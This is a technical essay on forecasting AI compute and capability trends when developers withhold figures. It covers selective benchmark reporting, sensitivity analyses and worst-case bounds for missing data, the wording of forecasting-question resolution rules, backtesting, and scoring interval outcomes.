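There are good reasons to suspect that developers report benchmark scores selectively. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. A table that lists those scores under one name therefore doesn't describe any single model. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that developers of frontier models rarely publish results on responsible AI benchmarks. Statistical tests for selective reporting give less clear results.

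Ho and colleagues looked for such a difference in the data behind their capability index. They divided benchmarks into two groups: those on which at least one of eight leading developers had reported a result, and those on which none had. To keep the difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, nine in the first group and ten in the second. They then estimated each model's capability twice, once from each group.

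Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers report than on other benchmarks. The frontier usually advances 0.55 units a year, so this difference equals about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences as large, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37, so Ho and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimize for benchmarks or report them strategically.

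This doesn't rule out a moderate effect. If the tests are two-sided and the errors roughly normal, the average p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of about 0.10 units. The 90% interval would then reach 0.28 units, or half a year of progress. The comparison is also better at detecting broad tuning for popular tests than withheld results. If a developer publishes coding scores for three models and withholds a bad one for a fourth, the coding benchmark stays in the same group and the bad score appears nowhere. Epoch AI also ran some of the benchmarks itself, so those scores didn't depend on what developers chose to publish. Ho and colleagues had also left out models that were heavily optimized for one benchmark, which removed some of the clearest cases of tuning.

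Howe applied Heckman's method to results for the most-reported datasets in each task, collected by Papers with Code, a website that closed in 2025. The aim was to test whether researchers tended to report results that were better than their method's other scores would predict. Howe had no instrument available. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation was exactly 1 or −1, the limits of its range, which is a sign that the fit failed. The other five estimates included both positive and negative values. The correlation was 0.87 for two versions of the image benchmark ImageNet, which suggests that researchers reported favourable results, but −0.90 for machine translation.

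Howe presents the failed fits only as a caution about method, and they aren't evidence of selective reporting. The data also come from research papers, so they are weak evidence of how companies choose scores for a product launch. Howe suggests conference page limits and dataset release dates as possible instruments. Release dates seem more useful for company reports, because a developer can't report a score on a test that didn't exist when its model came out. But newer tests are often harder, so the forecaster would also have to adjust for difficulty.

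One direct check is to compare a developer's score with someone else's for the same model and benchmark. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one kind of source, either the developer or outsiders. When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Selective reporting can cause such differences, but so can different prompts and settings. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn only that developers' scores "may be optimistically biased" compared with independent ones.

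| Evidence | Result | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Gap of 0.12 units, not significant | Higher capability across widely reported benchmarks | Individual withheld scores |
| Howe | 8 of 13 fits broke down | Selection on hidden values, given an instrument | Almost anything without one |
| Reuel and colleagues | 51.9% of comparable scores diverge | Disagreement between published scores | Scores that nobody published |

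The result from Ho and colleagues gives some reason to think that selective reporting hasn't greatly distorted the overall trend in capability, but much less reason to trust an imputed score for a particular benchmark that a developer left out of its announcement.

### Varying the assumption

If the data can't show how far withheld values differ from published ones, the forecaster can state an assumed difference and vary it. Medical statisticians call this a delta adjustment. *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* describes a procedure in which the analyst fits an imputation model as if data were missing at random, adds a fixed amount δ to the predictions for missing cases, and repeats the analysis for a range of δ.

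For an average, the adjustment is simple enough to do by hand:

true average = published average + wδ

where w is the withheld share and δ is how far the withheld values exceed the published ones on average. In the invented example, w is zero in year 0 and 0.75 in year 3, so annual growth is (1.31 + 0.75δ)/3 OOM.

| δ (OOM) | Withheld models' size relative to published ones | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
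| −0.30 | Half | 2.3 times |
| 0 | Equal | 2.7 times |
| 0.30 | 2 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.66 | 4.5 times | 4.0 times |
| 0.85 | 7 times | 4.5 times |
| 1.00 | 10 times | 4.9 times |

Suppose the forecaster wants to know whether compute is growing at least fourfold a year. The answer changes at a δ of 0.66, called the tipping point. The forecaster can then report that growth is below fourfold unless withheld models are typically more than 4.5 times larger than published ones. Readers can judge that condition for themselves, which they can't do with a single growth rate.

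The range of δ needs a justification from outside the published data. *Analyses of Sensitivity* recommends asking subject experts. *Sensitivity Analyses for Missing in Repeatedly Measured Outcome Data* sets the largest shift at a multiple of the residual standard deviation, and uses a multiple of two in its simulations. That rule can make the range too narrow here, because withholding figures for the largest models also reduces the spread of the published ones. Twice the published spread in year 3 is 0.49 OOM, which would exclude the true δ of 0.85. Using the spread from year 0, before withholding began, extends the range to 1.0 OOM, which includes the true value.

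*A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* suggests using different shifts for different groups of patients, and a forecaster can do the same for companies. For example, δ might be zero for a company that withholds the size of every model, and large for one that publishes only its small models. A Bayesian forecaster can give δ a probability distribution instead of a list of values, but the published figures won't narrow that distribution, so the result will always depend on the initial choice.

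For percentage scores, the shift δ must be in logits to keep the result between 0 and 100. For the invented model with a predicted ARC-AGI score of 88%, a δ of −0.5 lowers the score to 82% and a δ of −1 lowers it to 73%. The score falls below 80% when δ is below about −0.6, which would reverse a forecast that the model would exceed 80%.

The same approach helps interpret the flat parameter series. If the largest model had 1 trillion parameters three years ago and sizes have doubled every year, the largest would now have 8 trillion. The widened estimate for GPT-5.5 described earlier has a midpoint of 3.3 trillion and a 90% interval from 0.63 to 17 trillion. If its errors are normal on a log scale, there is about a 19% chance that GPT-5.5 has more than 8 trillion parameters and a 12% chance that it has fewer than 1 trillion. Assuming that GPT-5.5 is typical of the largest closed models, the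 largest models therefore probably grew, but less than doubled each year.

### Worst-case bounds

A forecaster unwilling to choose a range for δ can calculate bounds that hold under every possible pattern of withholding. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes these worst-case bounds as the widest range of values consistent with the observed data.

The lower bound on the share of models above a given size assumes that every model whose size is withheld is below it, and the upper bound assumes that every one is above it. The gap between the bounds equals the share of models whose sizes are withheld. For example, 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released through an API. Suppose nobody knows the sizes of those 45, and 4 of the other 50 exceed 1 trillion parameters. The share above 1 trillion is then between 4 and 49 models out of 95, or 4% to 52%. If developers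 withhold more than half the values, the median has no bounds.

When some values are missing, their average has worst-case bounds only if the values have limits. Suppose that 12 of 20 models have published scores averaging 70% and the other 8 have none. The average for all 20 is at least 0.6 × 70 = 42%, if every missing score is zero, and at most 82%, if every missing score is 100%. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) derives the general rule that the gap between the bounds equals the range of possible values times the missing share.

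Training compute has no natural maximum, so a forecaster needs outside limits, such as the most compute that available chips could provide. If every withheld model in year 3 of the invented example lies between 1 OOM below the published average and 2 OOM above it, the true average is between 0.56 and 2.81, and growth is between 1.5 and 8.7 times a year. That range includes the true rate of 4.5 but is too wide for most decisions.

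Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case analysis in 1954 and later judged its ranges too wide to be useful. Manski answers that narrowing the range requires stronger, less credible assumptions, and that researchers should make this trade-off openly. In the example, assuming only that withheld models are on average at least as large as published ones raises the lower limit from 1.5 to 2.7 times a year. For the benchmark, assuming that withheld scores are on average no better than published ones lowers the upper limit from 82% to 70%.

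An instrument can narrow the bounds further. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose patients' survival rates have bounds of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must lie where the ranges overlap, at 50–60%. The two widest ranges set those limits. A forecaster could similarly compare models released shortly before and after a disclosure rule took effect. This assumes that the rule changed what developers published but not what they trained, and a developer that rushed out its largest model before the deadline would break that assumption.

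## Writing, testing and scoring the forecast

Withheld figures also make a forecast hard to score, because nobody can tell whether it was right until somebody publishes an answer. A forecaster can reduce this problem by basing the question on evidence that will probably exist and separately estimating the probability that it will.

### A real question about 10^27 FLOP

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) opened on 17 September 2025 and closes on 1 June 2027. Forecasters give one probability that a US developer will reach 10^27 FLOP and another for developers elsewhere. The rules cover most of the ways in which the figure might fail to appear:

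- A developer's own statement outranks any outside estimate.
- Without a statement, the administrators use Epoch AI's estimate, whatever its confidence rating.
- If a model comes out with no compute figure, they wait for Epoch AI's estimate. They then date a "Yes" back to the model's publication and don't score forecasts made after that date.
- If there are no developer statements and Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates, they consult experts or other research organizations.
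- If new information shows that a model published before the question opened had already reached 10^27, they void the question.

The rules still have gaps. The title is about training a model, but the rules count only models published by 31 May 2027, so a run that finishes in May and leads to a release in July doesn't count. The fallback to experts applies only if Epoch AI stops publishing estimates altogether. Epoch is more likely to keep publishing but never estimate the model in question, since it doesn't infer the compute of reasoning models from their scores. The rules set no date for the administrators to stop waiting for an estimate. They also don't cover bounds, so a figure of "more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP" would leave the answer open.

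A tighter version could read:

> By 30 November 2027, will a developer state, or Epoch AI's Large-Scale AI Models dataset list, training compute of at least 10^27 FLOP for a model published by 31 May 2027? The dataset counts as it stands on 30 November. If the two sources disagree about a model, the developer's figure applies. A developer's statement of "at least X" counts as Yes if X is 10^27 or more. If X is lower, the dataset's figure applies. If neither source gives a qualifying figure by 30 November, the answer is No.

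This wording names the source, the edition and the date, and the question can always be resolved. "No" now includes the case where a larger run exists but nobody has disclosed it.

### The largest run and the largest listed run

That makes it a question about a listing, which can have a very different probability from a question about the run itself. Suppose a forecaster's distribution for the log10 compute of the largest run is normal, with a mean of 26.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The chance that the run reached 10^27 is then 31%. If Epoch AI estimates the run with an independent error of 0.29 orders of magnitude, the figure for its Confident class, the standard deviation of the listed value is √(0.4² + 0.29²) = 0.49, and the chance that it reaches 10^27 is 34%. With a Speculative estimate the chance is 42%, because a larger error is more likely to push the listed value above 10^27.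 If there is only a 50% chance that Epoch lists any figure, the probability of a qualifying listing falls to 17% for a Confident estimate and 21% for a Speculative one.

In mid-December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a crowd consensus of 81% for a US developer and 55% for a non-US one. A "Yes" normally requires a developer's statement or an estimate from Epoch AI, so even if the run was certain, 81% makes sense only if the chance of such a statement or estimate was at least 81%. That seems high given how little the leading developers disclose. Some forecasters may have answered the question as worded in its title and paid less attention to the resolution rules.

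A question can also depend on an institution that never makes the required finding. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a deadline of 2026. The community put the chance at 90%, and Metaculus annulled the question with a resolution date of 20 January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 passed the threshold the following month, but the question required a government finding.

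### Questions that depend on a comparable measurement

In late 2025, a METR researcher polled colleagues on how long the best 50% time horizon would be at the end of 2026, "conditional on METR reporting something analogous to today's time horizon metric". On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32. They put the chance of getting a usable answer at only about 60%, because METR had too few tasks longer than 8 hours. Multiplying 68% by 60% gives a 41% chance that METR would publish a comparable figure above 16 hours. That leaves a 19% chance of a comparable figure of 16 hours or less and a 40% chance of no comparable figure, which is the largest source of doubt and would be missing from a forecast that quoted only the 68%.

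The poll's phrase "something analogous" needed a definition. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's next results on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks than the original set and more open-ended ones, where models are weaker. The measure has the same name, but the same model could get a different horizon on the new mix of tasks. The poll could have avoided this ambiguity by naming an edition. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labels its editions 1.0 and 1.1, so a question can specify "1.1, or any successor that METR plots on the same chart".

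The prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* handled some of this better. It divided the possible answers into half-open ranges, the last two being 16 to 24 hours and 24 hours or more, and allowed two months after the deadline for late measurements. It could also resolve as "N/A" if METR's later tests were too different to compare.

But METR's result of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview fits both of the top ranges. Two months is also a short time to allow for METR to publish a result. METR added Gemini 3 Pro to its chart 77 days after release, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 55 days each. In early September 2026 it still had no horizon for GPT-5.5, released in April. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, so a question about "the longest horizon METR has published" is safer than one about "the longest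 horizon of any model".

### Backtesting with realistic gaps

A backtest applies a forecasting method to the past, where the answers are available. For withheld figures, it should also recreate the gaps:

1. Choose a past date, and rebuild the table as a forecaster would have seen it then. Leave out later models, later estimates and later corrections.
2. Hide some of the known values in the pattern in which real ones are missing. If today's gaps are mostly the largest models of a few companies, hide the largest models of a few companies.
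3. Replace hidden values with the bounds that outsiders would have had, such as a legal threshold or a chip-time ceiling.
4. Fit the trend, forecast the hidden values and the later ones, and record a 90% interval for each.
5. Repeat from other dates, and count how often the intervals contain the truth.

Hiding values at random makes a method look better than it is. Take the earlier invented example, in which the withheld share rises from none in year 0 to 75% in year 3, and suppose there are 20 models a year. If the test hides those shares at random, the yearly averages of the published values are still unbiased. A weighted line through them forecasts the average for year 6 with a 90% interval of 0.59 OOM either way, and about nine in ten such intervals contain the truth. If the test hides the same number of values but chooses the largest models, the same method's forecast is 1.25 OOM too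 low, and almost none of the intervals contain the truth.

The right pattern for hiding values is uncertain because a forecaster can copy the visible features of today's gaps, such as developer, release date and whether the weights are open, but can't observe how strongly withholding depends on size. The backtest therefore needs several hiding rules. Most of its values also have to come from before 2023, when developers still published them, so a method can pass the test and still fail because the industry has changed.

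When a method is tested on held-out data, similar cases can leak information about one another. To compare ways of fitting time horizons, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) left out a whole family of tasks at a time, because tasks in one family resemble each other. A curve with the same slope for every model best predicted the missing results, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. The equivalent for compute is to hide every figure from one developer at once, since figures for its other models would show how large its models tend to be.

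In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with the time a task takes people. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend that did well in a backtest over the first range may not do as well over the second.

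The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a simple backtest. A straight line fitted to the six record scores from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025 rises 14.0 points a year. Extended ten months, it predicts 162.1 for 9 June 2026, with a 90% interval of 157.3 to 166.8. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, released that day, a score of 162.5. The six records between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 also fall inside their intervals.

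This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than seven independent correct forecasts would be, because all seven come from one fitted line. The test also breaks the rule in step 1, because the six early scores come from Epoch AI's refitted 2026 table, which draws on tests that nobody had run in August 2025. A stricter version would need a copy of the table saved at that date.

Even with independent forecasts, the number of hits is a rough measure. A method whose 90% intervals are calibrated will still get 16 or fewer hits out of 20 about 13% of the time, and 15 or fewer about 4% of the time. A method can also hit every time by giving very wide intervals, so the forecaster needs a score that rewards narrow ones too.

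### Scoring an interval outcome

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened, so the best possible score is zero. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probabilities they believe. When the outcome is known only to lie within an interval, the score uses the total probability the forecast gave to that interval.

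Suppose that the evidence eventually places a model's log10 compute in [26.5, 27.0]. A normal forecast centred on 26.8 with a spread of 0.4 gave that interval a probability of

Φ((27.0 − 26.8)/0.4) − Φ((26.5 − 26.8)/0.4) = 0.691 − 0.227 = 0.46

and scores ln 0.46 = −0.77. A forecast centred on 26.3 with the same spread gave it 0.27 and scores −1.31. The next table adds two worse forecasts, and shows what happens if the evidence provides only the lower limit.

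| Forecast (centre, spread) | Probability of [26.5, 27.0] | Score | Probability of at least 26.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.8, 0.4 | 0.46 | −0.77 | 0.77 | −0.26 |
| 26.3, 0.4 | 0.27 | −1.31 | 0.31 | −1.18 |
| 26.3, 0.1 | 0.02 | −3.78 | 0.02 | −3.78 |
| 28.0, 0.4 | 0.006 | −5.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The third forecast has the same centre as the second but scores far worse because it was much too confident. The fourth scores worst of all when the interval has an upper limit and best when it doesn't. If most outcomes are lower bounds, as they often are for compute, forecasters can score well by always guessing high.

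Scores also depend on how precise the evidence is. If the evidence had narrowed the outcome to [26.7, 26.8], the first forecast would score −2.32, even though its centre would still be very close. Forecasters can therefore compare scores only on the same outcomes. Treating the interval's midpoint as the exact answer doesn't solve this, because the score would then use the height of the curve at one point. That height isn't a probability, so the score can't be meaningfully averaged with the others.

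A forecast that includes the chance of disclosure can be scored in two parts. If METR had published a comparable horizon above 16 hours, the staff poll would have scored ln 0.6 = −0.51 on disclosure and ln 0.68 = −0.39 on size, for a total of −0.90. If METR had published no comparable figure, the poll would have scored ln 0.4 = −0.92 on disclosure, and its size forecast would not have been scored.

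A result reported only as a lower bound may not show whether a forecast was too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted the best time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By March, she already considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A normal curve fitted to her three figures on a log scale gives a 76% probability to a horizon of at least 16 hours, which would score −0.28 against METR's result for Mythos Preview. With the cautious lower limit of 8.5 hours, the score would be −0.04. Neither score can show whether Cotra was right to think her median too low, because both limits are below it.

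### When the published figure changes

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026 with a time horizon of about 14.5 hours. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its analysis, which lowered the figure to 12 hours. A question about whether the model's horizon exceeded 13 hours would have resolved yes in February and no after the correction.

The mistake was a penalty in the fitting procedure that favoured flatter curves of success against task length. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so flattening its curve moves the 50% point to longer tasks, while flattening a weak model's curve moves it to shorter ones. METR reports that the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

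Because the error varied between models, it also affected the trend. Suppose horizons rose from 1 hour to 16 in 16 months, doubling every 4 months. If a correction cuts only the last value by 20%, to 12.8 hours, the doubling time rises to 4.35 months. Cutting every model's value by the same percentage would have left the doubling time unchanged.

Such corrections usually change growth rates less than individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis included people's failed attempts. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people. This possible bias remains untested and could change the doubling time too.

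A question about a figure that might change should specify either the first published value or the value on a fixed later date. Using the first published value gives a quicker answer but keeps any mistakes, while a later date allows for corrections, which forecasters should then factor in as a possibility. Possible revisions add little uncertainty to a wide forecast. Cotra's forecast, for example, has a spread of about 0.25 OOM, and adding an independent revision error of 0.1 OOM raises it to only 0.27. Revisions matter much more when the current value is close to the question's threshold.

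Definitions also change. Epoch AI clarified its criterion for frontier models in May 2025, and in July it extended its documentation from notable models to every model it records. After such a change, a question about "the number of models in Epoch AI's database" could have a different answer even if no new models had been trained. The forecaster should save a dated copy of the table with each forecast to settle disputes and allow later backtests.

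### A model forecast

Here is a short forecast for the 10^27 question, with judgement filling the gaps in the evidence:

> This forecast was made in early December 2026. The largest training run behind any model published by 31 May 2027 will have used between 6 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^27 FLOP (80% interval), with a median of 2 × 10^27. There is a 78% chance that it used at least 10^27 FLOP, and a 40% chance that a developer states, or Epoch AI lists, a figure that high by 30 November 2027. The forecast assumes that the largest run completed by early December used between 5 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^27 FLOP (80% interval), that the compute used in the largest run grows by a factor of 3 to 5 a year, and that models published by the end of May finish training about three months after this forecast. It also assumes a 50% chance that a qualifying figure appears if a run reaches 10^27 FLOP, and a 5% chance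 that an estimate wrongly puts a run there if none does. Evidence that a developer trained one model across several large sites would raise the range, and a credible statement that a leading company's newest flagship used less than 10^27 FLOP would lower it. A new disclosure rule would raise the 40% but not change the 78%. The 40% would fall if Epoch AI stopped estimating the compute of closed models.
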